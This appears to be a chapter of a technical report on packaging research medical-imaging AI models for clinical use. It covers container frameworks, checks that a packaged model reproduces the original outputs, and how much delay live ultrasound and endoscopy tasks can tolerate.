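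| MONAI Deploy | DICOM images in; DICOM results out | Operators around the model, rules for choosing images, and custom output code where needed |
| MHub.ai | Usually DICOM images in; standard result files out | A Dockerfile, a wrapper, a workflow file, a model description, and sample images with expected output |
| PACS-AI | Examinations from the PACS in; results in the viewer and archive out | A manifest, an adapter and a Model Facts label; an AI agent can draft the manifest and adapter |

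### When to wrap and when to standardise

The main reason to wrap research code unchanged is that, before the first clinic session, researchers don't know whether anyone will find the tool useful. If they spend three months cleaning up the code and converting the model, and the first operator then shows that the tool solves the wrong problem, most of that work is wasted. Rewriting can also change the model's outputs, in which case the clinic would be testing a different model from the one the group published.

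Gupta, Erdal and colleagues argue for standards in *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging*, because hospitals differ in their scanning methods, computer systems and working habits, and a tool built for one won't easily move to another. Standard output also lets results appear where clinicians already look. At the Mayo Clinic, researchers used MONAI Deploy to package a model that searches chest X-rays for implanted devices that could be dangerous in an MRI scanner. It returns its findings as a DICOM report, so a radiologist can see them in a clinical viewer, whereas the Copenhagen group's results stay on a separate tablet.

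A standard format does not guarantee that a tool saves time. Gupta and colleagues also describe a commercial program at Guy's and St Thomas' in London that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray. It received images through DICOM, but radiologists had to forward each examination by hand. A study about three months after its introduction found no significant time saving, most likely because of the manual forwarding. In the prostate study, too, the radiologist had to select and send the images.

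Standards can also go out of use. Harmon and colleagues note that developers moved from Clara Deploy, an earlier NVIDIA system, to MONAI, partly because Clara Deploy's source code was not public. A group that had packaged its model for Clara Deploy might have had to redo much of that work.

The two approaches can be combined. MHub.ai and PACS-AI standardise how a model receives images and returns results, and can leave untidy research code unchanged. Rewriting that code for speed or reliability is a separate decision. For a few sessions with one scanner, a Dockerfile and an adapter are enough. A standard interface is worth the effort once a second hospital wants to try the model or the results need to enter patients' records. Rewriting for speed makes sense only if the measured delay is too long for the task.

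AI agents may move that point earlier. If an agent can draft an adapter and a manifest in minutes, a standard interface takes much less work to build, and a bare wrapper saves less effort. The researchers still have to check the result, and checking may become most of the work.

A finished container preserves a working copy of the software, but rebuilding it from the Dockerfile a year later may not produce the same software. Nürnberg and colleagues explain that a rebuild can fetch newer versions of some libraries, which may cause an error or alter the model's output. Listing exact versions helps only if those libraries also fix the versions of everything they use. A group that expects to return to a model should therefore keep both the finished container and the Dockerfile.

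### Where isolation stops

The program that runs Docker containers normally has root access, or unrestricted control of the computer. Docker warns that anyone who can control this program can start a container that can read and change every file on the machine. Only trusted users should have that control. Docker can also run without root access, in "rootless" mode, but a team would need to check that its video and graphics hardware still work.

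Hospital IT departments may refuse to allow Docker for this reason. Nürnberg and colleagues list the need for root access to install Docker as a limitation of MHub.ai and suggest adding support for Singularity, another container system. The Copenhagen group reduced the risk by running everything on a separate computer that received only the scanner's video. Root access to that computer doesn't give anyone control of the scanner, but it exposes any patient videos saved there. On an archive server inside the hospital network, a mistake could affect far more data.

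A container can include CUDA, the NVIDIA software that lets a program use a graphics processor (GPU), but CUDA must be compatible with the driver that controls the GPU, which is installed on the host computer. According to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, a newer driver can run software built with an older version of CUDA, but an older driver can run newer software only under certain conditions and sometimes needs an extra package. Old research code on an updated computer is therefore less of a problem than a new model on a hospital workstation that hasn't been updated for years. NVIDIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes an example of an error message saying that the container was built for a later driver.

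Updating the driver may not be possible if the GPU is old. According to NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, driver series 580 is the last to support three older generations of the company's GPUs, and that support ends in 2028. Wong and colleagues ran their speed tests on a workstation whose two GPUs both belong to those generations. In the clinic they avoided the problem by using a computer without an NVIDIA GPU, but each prediction took longer than on the workstation's GPUs.

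Isolating a program does not prevent it from giving wrong answers. Docker can detect that a program has stopped, but not whether its predictions make sense. OpenCV, which the Copenhagen broadcaster uses to read video, stores the colours of each pixel in the order blue, green, red, while many models expect red, green, blue. If the adapter doesn't swap them, the model runs without any error on images with the wrong colours. This would hardly affect grey ultrasound images, but it could badly mislead a model for endoscopy. Docker would also not have detected the problem with the Toronto kidney model, which labelled every kidney as obstructed because of a change in file format.

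Even a correctly packaged model can make many mistakes. In the first phase of the prostate study, the software ran successfully in 98% of cases, but it marked at least one lesion in 21 of the 27 scans where the radiologist had found nothing suspicious. Some of those marks may have been right. In the second phase, the radiologist accepted for biopsy 23 areas that only the model had found at first, and 11 of them contained cancer. The team had to take tissue samples to find out which marks were right.

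## Checking that the packaged model still gives its original answers

A packaged model can start normally and return plausible results that differ from those of the published model. In that case the published accuracy no longer applies, and clinicians who dislike the tool may be reacting to a packaging mistake. To check for this, a team has to run both models on the same images and compare the answers. Wong and colleagues ran their original code and their framework side by side on three computers, but report only how long each took.

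### How answers change without an error message

Researchers usually keep a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in a separate file. PyTorch normally stops with an error if the file doesn't match the network. Programmers can turn this check off to reuse part of an older model, and PyTorch then ignores any entries that don't match, as Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Saving and Loading Models*. Layers without matching entries keep their starting values, which are often random, but the model still gives an answer for every image. Inkawhich also warns programmers to switch the model to evaluation mode before using it. Some layers work differently during training (one kind randomly ignores part of its input), so a model left in training mode gives inconsistent results.

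Other differences arise before the image reaches the network. Software libraries vary slightly in how they decode the image file, resize the picture and put the colours in the expected format. *SysNoise* (2023) reports how much accuracy more than 20 networks lost when one such detail changed after training. The figures below are for ResNet-50, a common image classifier whose accuracy on everyday photographs was 76.39% before any change.

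| What changed after training | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Library that decodes the image file | 0.98 on average |
| Method of resizing | 0.75 on average, 1.69 at worst |
| Colours converted to a video format and back | 0.09 |
| 8-bit whole numbers in place of 32-bit decimals | 0.06 |
| Rounding of image size inside the network | 1.24 |
| All of these together | 3.95 |

Resizing methods with the same name can give different results in different libraries. Pillow and OpenCV, two popular image libraries, both offer "bilinear" resizing, but a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's version scored 76.6% with it and 75.3% with OpenCV's. The 1.3-point drop understates how many answers changed, because some wrong answers became right. Medical images may be more or less sensitive to this difference than everyday photographs.

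A new version of the same library can have a similar effect. When a program shrinks an image, it can first smooth out fine detail that would otherwise turn into false patterns, a step called antialiasing. PyTorch's documentation page *Resize* warns that its image tools may treat the same picture differently depending on how the program stores it, and that this may significantly change a network's performance. PyTorch changed the default antialiasing setting in version 0.17 of those tools, so an old script that relies on the default may prepare its images differently after a rebuild, even if its code hasn't changed.

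Running the original code in a container avoids some of these problems because it preserves the network's internal steps, which converting to another format can change. In tests on street scenes, changing how the network enlarges its internal maps lowered one outlining model's score by 3.1 points, while changing the decoder had almost no effect. But images are often prepared in the adapter, which somebody writes from scratch for the new system, so that preparation can still differ from the original.

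Hardware also causes smaller differences. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) therefore doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a GPU. Such a difference changes the model's answer only if the image was already close to the dividing line between two answers.

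Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, made small changes to medical images until a model gave the right answer on one GPU and a different answer when split across several. With a small ResNet, they succeeded for 21% to 27% of images, depending on the setup. When they ran the most sensitive layers at higher numerical precision, the rate on two GPUs fell to zero. Because they searched for disagreements, these rates don't show how often an ordinary scan would be affected. The only unaltered inputs they tested were written medical questions.

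A capture box changes the input more visibly. The scanner may have enlarged the picture to fit its screen, the box may convert the colours to a compact video format, and the adapter then crops and shrinks the result. A model trained on saved files will therefore receive different pixels, even if the operator sees the same image.

### Measuring the overlap between two outlines

Classifications are easy to compare, but two outlines of an organ rarely match to the last pixel. The usual measure is Dice overlap, which runs from 0 for no shared pixels to 1 for a perfect match:

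Dice = 2 × (pixels in both outlines) ÷ (pixels in the first outline + pixels in the second)

Suppose the original model marks 1,000 pixels as fetal head, the packaged model marks 980, and 970 pixels are in both sets. The Dice score is 2 × 970 ÷ 1,980, or about 0.98. If neither model marks any pixels, the formula divides zero by zero, so the testers need a rule that counts this case as agreement.

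The same error lowers Dice more for a small structure than for a large one, as *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out. If two outlines of 1,000 pixels each share all but one pixel, Dice is 0.999, but if they have 20 pixels each, it is 0.95. A single pass mark is therefore too strict for a tiny structure or too lenient for a large one.

A high Dice score can also hide the loss of small structures when large ones are present, a problem that *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) illustrates. For example, the original model might mark one lesion of 10,000 pixels and another of 50, while the packaged model reproduces the first perfectly but misses the second. If the test treats both lesions as one region, Dice is still 0.998.

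Dice also does not depend on where the error is. If an outline of a thigh bone is 200 pixels long and 10 wide, losing three pixels of length at one end leaves Dice at 0.992 but makes the measured length 1.5% shorter. If a model supports measurements, the team should compare those too.

### MHub.ai's sample images and reference outputs

MHub.ai provides a public sample input for each of a model's workflows, using real images where possible, along with the output the model should produce. Its test program runs the model on the sample and writes a report that covers:

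- missing and extra files;
- differences in file size;
- any outlined structure whose Dice overlap with the reference is below 0.99;
- missing, extra or different entries in files of predictions.

Nürnberg and colleagues report that all 30 models passed the test. The MHub.ai team repeats it before publishing a new build, to check whether an updated library has changed a model's output. Users can also run the test on their own computers.

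However, the test can miss errors that were already in the package when the reference was created. Contributors create the reference by running the model on the sample, and the published procedure doesn't require them to use the original authors' installation. If they use the packaged version and it already swaps two colours, the reference will contain the same mistake, and every later build that repeats it will pass. The test can show that the package matches the published model only if the reference comes from the original code.

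Nürnberg and colleagues acknowledge that one sample also can't represent the variety of patients and scanners in a hospital, and that the test checks only whether two outputs are equivalent. So a model that outlines the wrong organ will pass if it outlines the same wrong organ every time.

### PACS-AI's benchmark examinations and audit

Kadoury and colleagues on the PACS-AI team found that some PyTorch libraries processed images differently from others, which led to inconsistent results. They don't name the libraries or say how large the differences were. They now ship each container with ten benchmark examinations so that every hospital can check that the model reproduces the team's predictions before using it.

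Ten examinations are enough to expose a fault that affects every image, such as a wrong resizing method, but a rarer fault can easily go unnoticed. If a fault affects 5% of examinations and the team picks ten at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten will show it. With 60 examinations, the chance falls to about 5%. A small set is more useful if the team deliberately includes unusual cases.

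A benchmark run would probably also have caught the missing model files that the team found when it audited its collection. It would have missed the label that named the wrong type of scan, because the label doesn't affect the predictions. Someone has to compare the label with the model to find that error.

The benchmark set should also include examinations that the model ought to reject. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 PACS-AI jobs failed over about six weeks in 2026, all because the examination lacked the type of image the model needed. The platform correctly stopped those jobs before the model ran. A simple adapter might have passed the wrong images to the model and displayed the result.

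### An acceptance test for research-code compatibility

The test below combines these practices with the demands of live video. It is not an established standard, and its pass marks are examples for a model that checks fetal standard planes.

| Stage | What the team does | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Runs 60 stored cases through the authors' own installation and saves every output | All 60 finish, and repeat runs agree closely |
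| Packaged run | Runs the same files through the container on the clinic computer | Scores differ by less than 0.01; Dice is at least 0.99 for large structures; any changed verdict was within 0.01 of the cut-off |
| Video replay | Plays the same cases into the capture box | At least 57 of 60 verdicts match, and the team can explain the rest |
| Crash and restart | Stops the model during the replay and lets it restart | Recording continues; the tablet removes the old result within three seconds; later answers match earlier ones |
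| Effort | Logs the hours spent and every change to the original code | No pass mark; the team reports the figures |

The 60 cases should include good and bad examples of each plane, images that score close to the model's cut-off, pictures from different scanners and a few unsuitable inputs. If the authors' installation no longer works, the team can compare the package's outputs with any the authors saved. Matching only the published accuracy is weaker evidence, because two versions can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

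The team should set the tolerances before it sees the packaged results. To find out how much variation is normal, it can run the original code several times, on both a GPU and a CPU if possible. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (2026) describes a more thorough method that varies the rounding between runs. For a model that outlines brain regions, the researchers recorded the lowest Dice overlap between runs, which shows the worst disagreement from rounding alone.

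Comparing scores as well as verdicts makes failures easier to interpret. If a score moves from 0.501 to 0.499 and the verdict flips, rounding is a likely cause. If a score drops from 0.95 to 0.60 and the verdict stays the same, the image preparation has probably changed, and the same change may flip the verdict on another image.

For the video replay, a laptop can show each case as a still picture for about five seconds. The Copenhagen framework skips frames when the model is slow, so with a moving clip the team could compare answers for different frames. The adapter should also save the exact frame behind each prediction. If an answer changes, the team can run the original code on that saved frame. The video path caused the change if the original code also gives the new answer, and the package caused it if the original code gives the old one.

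A laptop doesn't reproduce the scanner's menus and screen layout, so the team should finish by displaying a few saved examinations on the scanner itself. The team should run the crash test with the internet disconnected, because some research code downloads the model's weights each time it starts.

The log should record the hours needed to get a first prediction separately from the hours needed to get predictions that match the original model's. A team may have a working demonstration after an afternoon and then spend a week finding a resizing error. The log should also record whether the model's author did the work, since an outsider will usually need longer, and whether an AI agent wrote the adapter.

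### Passing the test and being accurate

A packaged model that passes this check reproduces the original's mistakes along with its correct answers. The Copenhagen group's PCBM was much less reliable on the rarer kinds of stored image, and a perfect copy would be too. Passing does establish that the clinicians are using the model the researchers meant to test, so if it performs badly, the team can look for the cause in the model or the setting.

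A failed test doesn't always mean lower accuracy. In *SysNoise*, one ResNet-50 scored 75.99% with the resizing method used in its training and 76.06% with another. The team should still find the cause, because average accuracy can stay about the same while the answers for some patients change.

The Toronto kidney model shows how easily a team could choose the wrong reference cases. A packaged copy would probably have passed a test on the model's original JPEG files. Converting those files to PNG would not have tested the new format fairly, because the converted images would still contain traces of JPEG compression. The team would have had to export the original scans again by the route it planned to use for new patients. Even a model that passes that test may do worse on patients unlike those in the reference set, and a silent trial can reveal this.

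## How much delay the framework adds and how much a task can bear

A packaged model can reproduce its original answers exactly but still deliver them too late to be useful. Latency is the time between an event and the system's response, such as the time from a fetal head appearing on the scanner to its label appearing on the tablet. It includes the time taken to run the model and the time taken by the surrounding equipment and software. Part of the latter is framework overhead, the extra time per frame when a model runs through the framework instead of directly.

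Wong and colleagues measured the overhead by running PCBM with and without the framework on a workstation, a laptop and the mini PC they took into the clinic. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from their averages.

| Computer and processor | Run directly (s per frame) | Through the framework (s per frame) | Reported difference (s) | Increase | Predictions per second through the framework |
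|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation, CPU | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.06 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 6% | 0.9 |
| Workstation, Quadro P5000 GPU | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Workstation, TITAN V GPU | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 18% | 2.5 |
| Laptop, CPU | 2.69 ± 0.56 | 2.75 ± 0.56 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Laptop, RTX 2070 Super GPU | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 15% | 2.2 |
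| Mini PC, CPU | 1.19 ± 0.09 | 1.23 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 3% | 0.8 |

On the mini PC, the reported difference is 0.03 seconds although the two averages are 0.04 apart. Rounding is enough to explain this.

The framework adds a similar delay on every machine, between 0.03 and 0.06 seconds per frame, so this matters more when the model itself runs quickly. It increases processing time per frame by about 3% on the mini PC but by 24% on the P5000, the fastest processor tested.

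The choice of computer affected speed far more than the framework's overhead did. With the framework, each frame took 0.92 seconds longer on the mini PC, which the hospital required for safety reasons, than on the P5000. That difference is about 15 times the overhead on the P5000. Removing the overhead entirely would have raised the mini PC's speed from 0.81 to 0.84 predictions a second, which an operator would have been very unlikely to notice.

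The same overhead, which slowed PCBM very little, would be a serious problem for a fast model. A model that needs 10 milliseconds (ms) per frame can process 100 frames a second. Adding 60 ms would bring the time per frame to 70 ms and cut the rate to about 14 frames a second.

The table shows that PCBM ran more slowly on the TITAN V than on the workstation's other GPU, even though the TITAN V is newer and, on paper, more powerful. Wong and colleagues don't explain why. PCBM runs three networks one after another on a single image, so the GPU may be idle much of the time while the code between them runs. If so, a more expensive GPU would not necessarily help, and a team should time each step of its model before buying one.

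### Frame rate and the age of a result

Frame rate is the number of frames that a system processes or shows per second. It is easy to confuse with latency, because the two are tied together when a model handles one frame at a time. Taking the mini PC's 1.23 seconds per frame, the sequence looks like this:

1. At 0 seconds, the web server sends the model a frame.
2. At 1.23 seconds, the result appears on the tablet, and the model starts on a new frame.
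3. At 2.46 seconds, the next result replaces it.

The operator therefore sees a result that is 1.23 to 2.46 seconds old, or about 1.85 seconds on average. On the P5000 the range would be 0.31 to 0.62 seconds. Capturing the video and drawing the web page add further delay.

If the operator slides the probe at one centimetre a second, the probe is at least 1.2 centimetres past a good head plane by the time the tablet reports it, and the message stays up until the probe is nearly 2.5 centimetres past. To use the advice, the operator has to go back and hold still, or scan slowly throughout. The novices who used the model in Copenhagen asked for a higher frame rate so they could move the probe faster.

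A higher frame rate alone would only partly meet that request. If four identical mini PCs took turns, with a new frame going to one of them every 0.31 seconds, the tablet would show more than three results a second. The display would look smoother, but it would still lag behind the probe because each result would be 1.23 seconds old when it appeared. To reduce that lag, the team has to shorten the time each frame takes.

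Processing frames in batches can increase latency. A GPU often processes 16 images more efficiently together than one at a time, which suits stored video. But at 30 frames a second, a live system would need about half a second to collect the batch before processing it.

An average can also hide occasional long waits. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran a small image classifier 50,000 times while other programs on the same computer wrote to disk and used a lot of memory. A typical run took 0.83 ms, but the slowest took 98 ms. The Copenhagen computer also writes video to disk while the model runs, so a team should report the slowest frames as well as the mean. The Copenhagen figures already show large variation on the laptop's CPU. If the ± values are standard deviations, as is usual, one frame might take two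 seconds and the next more than three.

### Filming a stopwatch

Wong and colleagues don't say where their timing starts and stops. It could have started when the capture box delivered a frame or when the web server passed it on, and stopped when the prediction came back or when the tablet displayed it. Their figures are good evidence of the difference between two ways of running PCBM, but they can't be taken as the delay an operator experienced.

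Researchers can measure the whole delay simply by filming a stopwatch. They run the stopwatch on the screen that feeds the system and film that screen and the final display together. In any frame, the final display shows an earlier time than the source screen, and the difference is the delay.

*Navigate Biopsy with Ultrasound under Augmented Reality Device* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a headset that shows live ultrasound images to a doctor guiding a needle. A screen showing a stopwatch replaced the scanner. A capture card read the stopwatch image, a computer processed it, and a camera behind the headset's glass filmed the result at 60 frames a second.

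The picture reached the headset 122 ms after it appeared on the first screen. The capture card and the screens added 106 ms before the computer had captured the image. The remaining 16 ms came afterwards, and Li and colleagues give this figure in their abstract as the additional latency. A doctor moving the probe experiences the full 122 ms. If the Copenhagen capture box is similarly slow, it adds more delay than the containers do.

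At 60 frames a second, the camera takes a picture every 17 ms, so a single reading can't resolve a 16 ms delay and the researchers have to average many readings. The measurement also leaves out the time the scanner needs to turn echoes into an image, because it begins at the scanner's screen.

The Copenhagen tablet shows verdicts as well as pictures, so a team would need to adapt the test. A laptop could feed the capture box a blank image, then switch to a stored head plane while a phone films both screens. The delay is the time from the switch to the new verdict. The team should repeat this perhaps 30 times at random moments, because the delay depends on how far the model has got with its previous frame. On the mini PC, the average should be about 1.85 seconds if capture and display take no time, so any excess is the time they add.

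Sinha and colleagues used a more precise version for a camera system. One circuit switched on a light in front of the camera and recorded when a sensor on the monitor detected it. Because the same clock timed both events, the researchers could measure differences of less than a millisecond. A research group testing a model that takes a second per frame doesn't need this precision.

### Whether containers cause the overhead

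Docker is unlikely to have caused the extra 0.03 to 0.06 seconds by slowing the model's calculations, because programs in a container run directly on the host's processor.

Prashanthi, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Characterization of Containerized DNN Training and Inference on Edge Accelerators*, ran three image classifiers inside Docker and directly on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer that costs about $2,000. The average times differed by 1.1% for the smallest model and by 0.13% and 0.04% for the others. Running them in Docker used 0.17 to 0.34 gigabytes more memory.

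An earlier version of the study had found a larger gap, which the researchers traced to PyTorch. NVIDIA's ready-made container and the direct installation both used PyTorch 2.0.0, but NVIDIA had built its copy from a different snapshot of the source code. The gap disappeared once both used the same build. Anyone who times a packaged model against the original should therefore check that the library builds are identical, not just the version numbers.

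A mismatch of that kind probably doesn't explain the Copenhagen overhead. If slower calculations caused the overhead, it should grow as the calculation gets longer. PCBM took almost 11 times as long on the laptop's CPU as on the P5000, yet the framework added 0.06 seconds in both cases. Slowing the P5000 run by 1.1%, the worst figure from the Jetson, would add less than 3 ms.

A fixed delay per frame suggests that the overhead comes from moving images between the components, though Wong and colleagues don't break it down. A full-HD colour frame contains about 6.2 megabytes of pixel values and has to pass from one container to another twice before the model can use it. Programs often compress an image or convert it to text before sending it, and the receiver has to reverse the process. The CPU normally does this work, which would explain why a GPU speeds up the model but leaves the overhead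 unchanged. The mini PC has the newest CPU of the three machines and the smallest overhead.

The way a system sends images can greatly affect the delay. Li and colleagues describe an earlier headset that received ultrasound images as PNG files, which added 80 ms and limited it to 25 frames a second. Their own software passed images of about 1.2 megabytes from the capture program to the display program in about 9 ms. The comparison is loose because the older system sent its files to a headset with a weak processor, but it suggests that a local transfer doesn't have to take 60 ms.

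The Jetson study can't test this explanation, because the researchers loaded all the images into memory before they started timing. Gupta and Nahrstedt (2025), in *Performance Characterization of Containers in Edge Computing*, did include live cameras and sensors, on the much weaker Raspberry Pi. Their results are too inconsistent to settle the question, because the text gives Docker's extra time for processor-heavy tasks as 0.56%, while the table shows 134 seconds with Docker and 95 without it.

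A team could find the cause in its own system by having each program record when it receives and sends each frame. All the containers on a computer share its clock, so these times can be compared directly.

If transfer causes the delay, there are fairly easy ways to reduce it. The broadcaster can crop the frame and shrink it to the size the model needs. A colour image 224 pixels square holds about 0.15 megabytes, a fortieth of the full frame. The resizing must match the original code exactly, though, or the model's outputs may change. Containers can also share an area of memory, so that one program writes the image there and the others read it without sending a copy. Intel's polyp detector avoids the transfer because it is a single program.

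### How old a result can be

A late result does harm only if something has changed since the model received the image. Nothing changes while a finished X-ray waits in a queue, so a delay of minutes, as with the archive route, may not matter unless the finding is urgent.

Some delay is also tolerable when the doctor is holding the view still. In *PolypSAM-Open*, Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues (2026) describe a model that outlines polyps and flags surgical instruments it might otherwise mistake for them. The model takes 166 ms per image, or about five frames of video at 30 frames a second. They conclude that its outlines would lag behind the picture during rapid movement, so they recommend using it when the endoscopist is holding the view on one spot.

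The mini PC's 1.23-second delay would probably be acceptable for a frozen ultrasound image as well. An operator who checked ten frozen images in an examination would wait about 12 seconds. These waits would add up over a day of appointments, but no result would be out of date, because the frozen image stays the same until the operator releases it.

Drawing a box on live endoscopy video leaves much less room for delay. In the Würzburg prototype, a box that arrived 320 ms late mostly missed the polyp. GI Genius had an acceptance limit of 120 ms for marker delay. Framework overhead of 60 ms would use half of that, not counting the time needed to run the model.

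*woma* (Tran and Dang, 2026) sets a stricter target for its endoscopy model. Some endoscopes produce 60 frames a second, which leaves 16.7 ms for each frame. Tran and Dang allow up to 8 ms for the network that all the tasks share, about 5 ms for the parts that find, outline and classify, and about 2 ms for combining information over time. The remaining 1.7 ms is a safety margin. This budget keeps the model in step with the video, but an endoscopist might not notice a delay of 17 ms, and a model that skipped every other frame could still draw its boxes well within 120 ms.

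*Edge Artificial Intelligence Device in Real-Time Endoscopy* (Gong and Bang, 2025) describes a classifier for growths in the colon that takes 2–3 ms per image on a GPU and 5–6 ms on a CPU. Expert endoscopists who used it during examinations noticed no delay, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and the timings cover only the classification of a small image. Still, the CPU timing shows that a model can run quickly without a GPU. PCBM takes over a second partly because it runs three networks.

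The limit for hand-guided ultrasound is the least certain. Jaeggi, Black and Salcudean (2026), in *Real-time, Directionality Aware 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction and Re-Slicing*, cite evidence that a visual delay of 69 ms disrupts manual tasks and that performance falls when touch feedback is delayed by about 150 ms. They work on remote ultrasound, where an expert steers a distant probe and sees the image only after it has crossed a network. The 69 ms figure comes from a 2005 experiment in which people tapped back and forth between targets.

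In the Copenhagen setup, the operator steers by the scanner's own screen, which the framework doesn't delay. Only the advice on the tablet is late, so the 69 ms limit doesn't apply directly. It would become relevant if the researchers showed the live picture beside the advice and people began to steer by it. Even then, 69 ms may not be a sharp threshold. Li and colleagues' headset showed its ultrasound picture 122 ms late, and their ten participants still hit the target in 95% of attempts with one needle technique and 98% with the other.

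Fast guidance for fetal scanning is technically possible. Di Vece, Cirigliano and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring proximity to standard planes during fetal brain ultrasound scanning*, built a model that estimates how many millimetres the current slice is from a standard plane of the brain. It runs at 39 frames a second on a compact NVIDIA device, or about 26 ms per frame, nearly 50 times as fast as PCBM on the mini PC. Delay matters especially here because the distance works as a "hotter/colder" signal, and a reading that is two seconds old may indicate "colder" while the probe is already moving back towards the plane. The researchers tested the model on recordings from 17 sonographers, so they don't know whether it makes the search quicker.

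| Task | What changes while the model is working | Evidence on timing | Mini PC's 1.2–2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a polyp on moving video | The camera moves away from the polyp | 120 ms acceptance limit for GI Genius; 16.7 ms per frame in Tran and Dang to match the fastest endoscopes | Far too slow |
| Advising an operator who is moving an ultrasound probe | The probe leaves the plane | 26 ms per frame in Di Vece and colleagues; no measured limit for late advice | Usable only if the operator moves slowly and waits |
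| Judging a held or frozen view | Very little, but the patient and operator are waiting | 166 ms per image in Hasan and colleagues | Probably acceptable |
| Reading a finished scan later | Nothing in the image | Minutes in the archive route | No difficulty |

None of these studies measured how late advice can be before it stops helping a sonographer. A team could find out by delaying a fast model's results by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds in different scans. If operators take no longer to find the plane with a half-second delay than with none, there is no reason to spend months removing it. The PRETUS team inserted similar pauses into recorded video, but this test would need live scanning.

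### Making the system faster

The easiest remedy is Wong and colleagues' option of running the model only on frozen images, although the model then can't help the user find the view. A researcher needs to change only the web server, so that it detects a frozen image, for instance by checking that successive frames are almost identical, and then requests one prediction. The model doesn't change, so its answers don't need to be checked again.

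A remote GPU can run the research code unchanged and still give continuous advice. Wong and colleagues propose one for heavy work that isn't urgent, but a rough calculation suggests that it could have helped PCBM during the scan too. An uncompressed full-HD frame takes about 0.05 seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection and 0.5 seconds over a 100-megabit one. PCBM needs another 0.31 seconds on the P5000 through the framework, so the result would take about 0.4 seconds on the faster connection or 0.8 on the slower one, compared with 1.23 on the mini PC. Compressing the frame would save more time on the slower connection, but it alters the pixels, so the team would have to compare the model's outputs again.

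Most of the extra work is outside the model. Someone has to set up a second computer, secure the connection and get permission for patient images to leave the room. The system also needs to handle a slow or failed network. It could fall back on the local CPU, provided the tablet shows the operator that results are now more delayed.

Optimised engines reduce the model's own running time by executing the trained network in fewer steps and moving less data to and from memory. An ordinary program may write the result of one step to memory, read it back to add a number, write it again and read it for the next step. An optimised engine can fuse these steps, so that the processor completes them all before writing the result to memory. Engines also choose the fastest version of each operation for the particular GPU, and they can use 16-bit numbers, which take half the space of the usual 32-bit ones.

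Tran and Dang timed one network in several engines on the same workstation GPU. The figures are in milliseconds per image and exclude capture and display.

| Engine | 32-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, the usual research library | 9.86 | 3.82 |
| ONNX Runtime | 11.94 | 7.15 |
| TensorRT, NVIDIA's engine | 4.83 | 3.08 |
| numbat, the researchers' own engine | 4.30 | 2.42 |

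Tran and Dang have an interest in numbat's success, but the other rows are useful even to a reader who doubts theirs. Converting the network to ONNX Runtime made it slower than leaving it in PyTorch. Moving to TensorRT with 32-bit numbers halved the time, but PyTorch was faster still with 16-bit numbers and a different memory layout for the image, changes that usually need only a few lines of code. After those changes, TensorRT saved less than another millisecond. A research group should therefore try the settings in its existing library before converting the network.

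Lower precision can change a model's answer when an image's score is close to the cut-off, so even a change of a few lines of code requires another comparison with the original. Tran and Dang's program uses 16-bit numbers by default, but they measured accuracy on unseen data with 32-bit numbers and assessed the effect of the lower precision separately.

Full conversion takes more work, because the team would have to convert each of PCBM's three networks. The mini PC has an Intel processor and no NVIDIA GPU, so it cannot run TensorRT, and the team would have to use something like OpenVINO instead. Gong and Bang wrote their system in C++, used 16-bit calculations where possible, fused layers, tuned the GPU's operations, reused its memory efficiently and divided the remaining work among CPU cores. That effort makes sense only once a tool has proved useful.

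Speeding up the model also increases the framework's share of the total time. If an engine halved PCBM's time on the P5000 from 0.25 to 0.125 seconds, the framework's overhead would bring the total to 0.185 seconds. About a third of that would be overhead, and reducing the transfers between containers would be the next sensible step.

### Holoscan and keeping the work on the GPU

NVIDIA Holoscan is a set of software tools for processing live data from cameras, medical devices and other sensors, designed to avoid needless copying between pipeline steps. Sinha and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, compared three ways of using Holoscan to take video from a camera, correct the colours and show the result on a monitor.

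In the conventional arrangement, the network card delivers each frame to the computer's main memory. The operating system alerts a program, which copies the frame to the GPU, starts the processing, waits for it to finish and passes the picture to the display. In a faster arrangement, the network card writes the frame straight into the GPU's memory, but the CPU still starts each step. In the researchers' new "GPU-resident" design, the CPU only sets everything up once. The GPU then checks for new frames, processes them and sends them to the monitor by itself.

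| Arrangement | Average time from camera to display | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 24 ms | 35 ms |
| Frames go directly to GPU memory | 16.2 ms | 18.8 ms |
| GPU-resident | 12.8 ms | 13.4 ms |

The more important gain is consistency. With the GPU-resident design, the delay varied by only 0.66 ms between the fastest and slowest frames, compared with 22 ms in the conventional arrangement. A surgical robot that reacts to a camera may need that consistency, because its control software can compensate for a constant delay more easily than a changing one.

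This test did not include an AI model, so the figures show only how fast the surrounding pipeline can be. It also used specialized hardware. The camera fed a special circuit board, which sent the frames through a high-end network card to a professional GPU. An ultrasound scanner's HDMI output would need different capture hardware to use the same route. Researchers would also have to rewrite the processing steps in C++ and set a fixed size for every image buffer before starting.

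Such a rewrite would be almost pointless for PCBM on the mini PC. Switching from the conventional arrangement to the GPU-resident one saved about 11 ms, less than 1% of the 1.23 seconds a prediction takes. For a model that runs in 10 ms and guides an instrument inside a patient, the same 11 ms would be slightly longer than the model's own running time.

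## Measuring whether the tool fits the clinician's work

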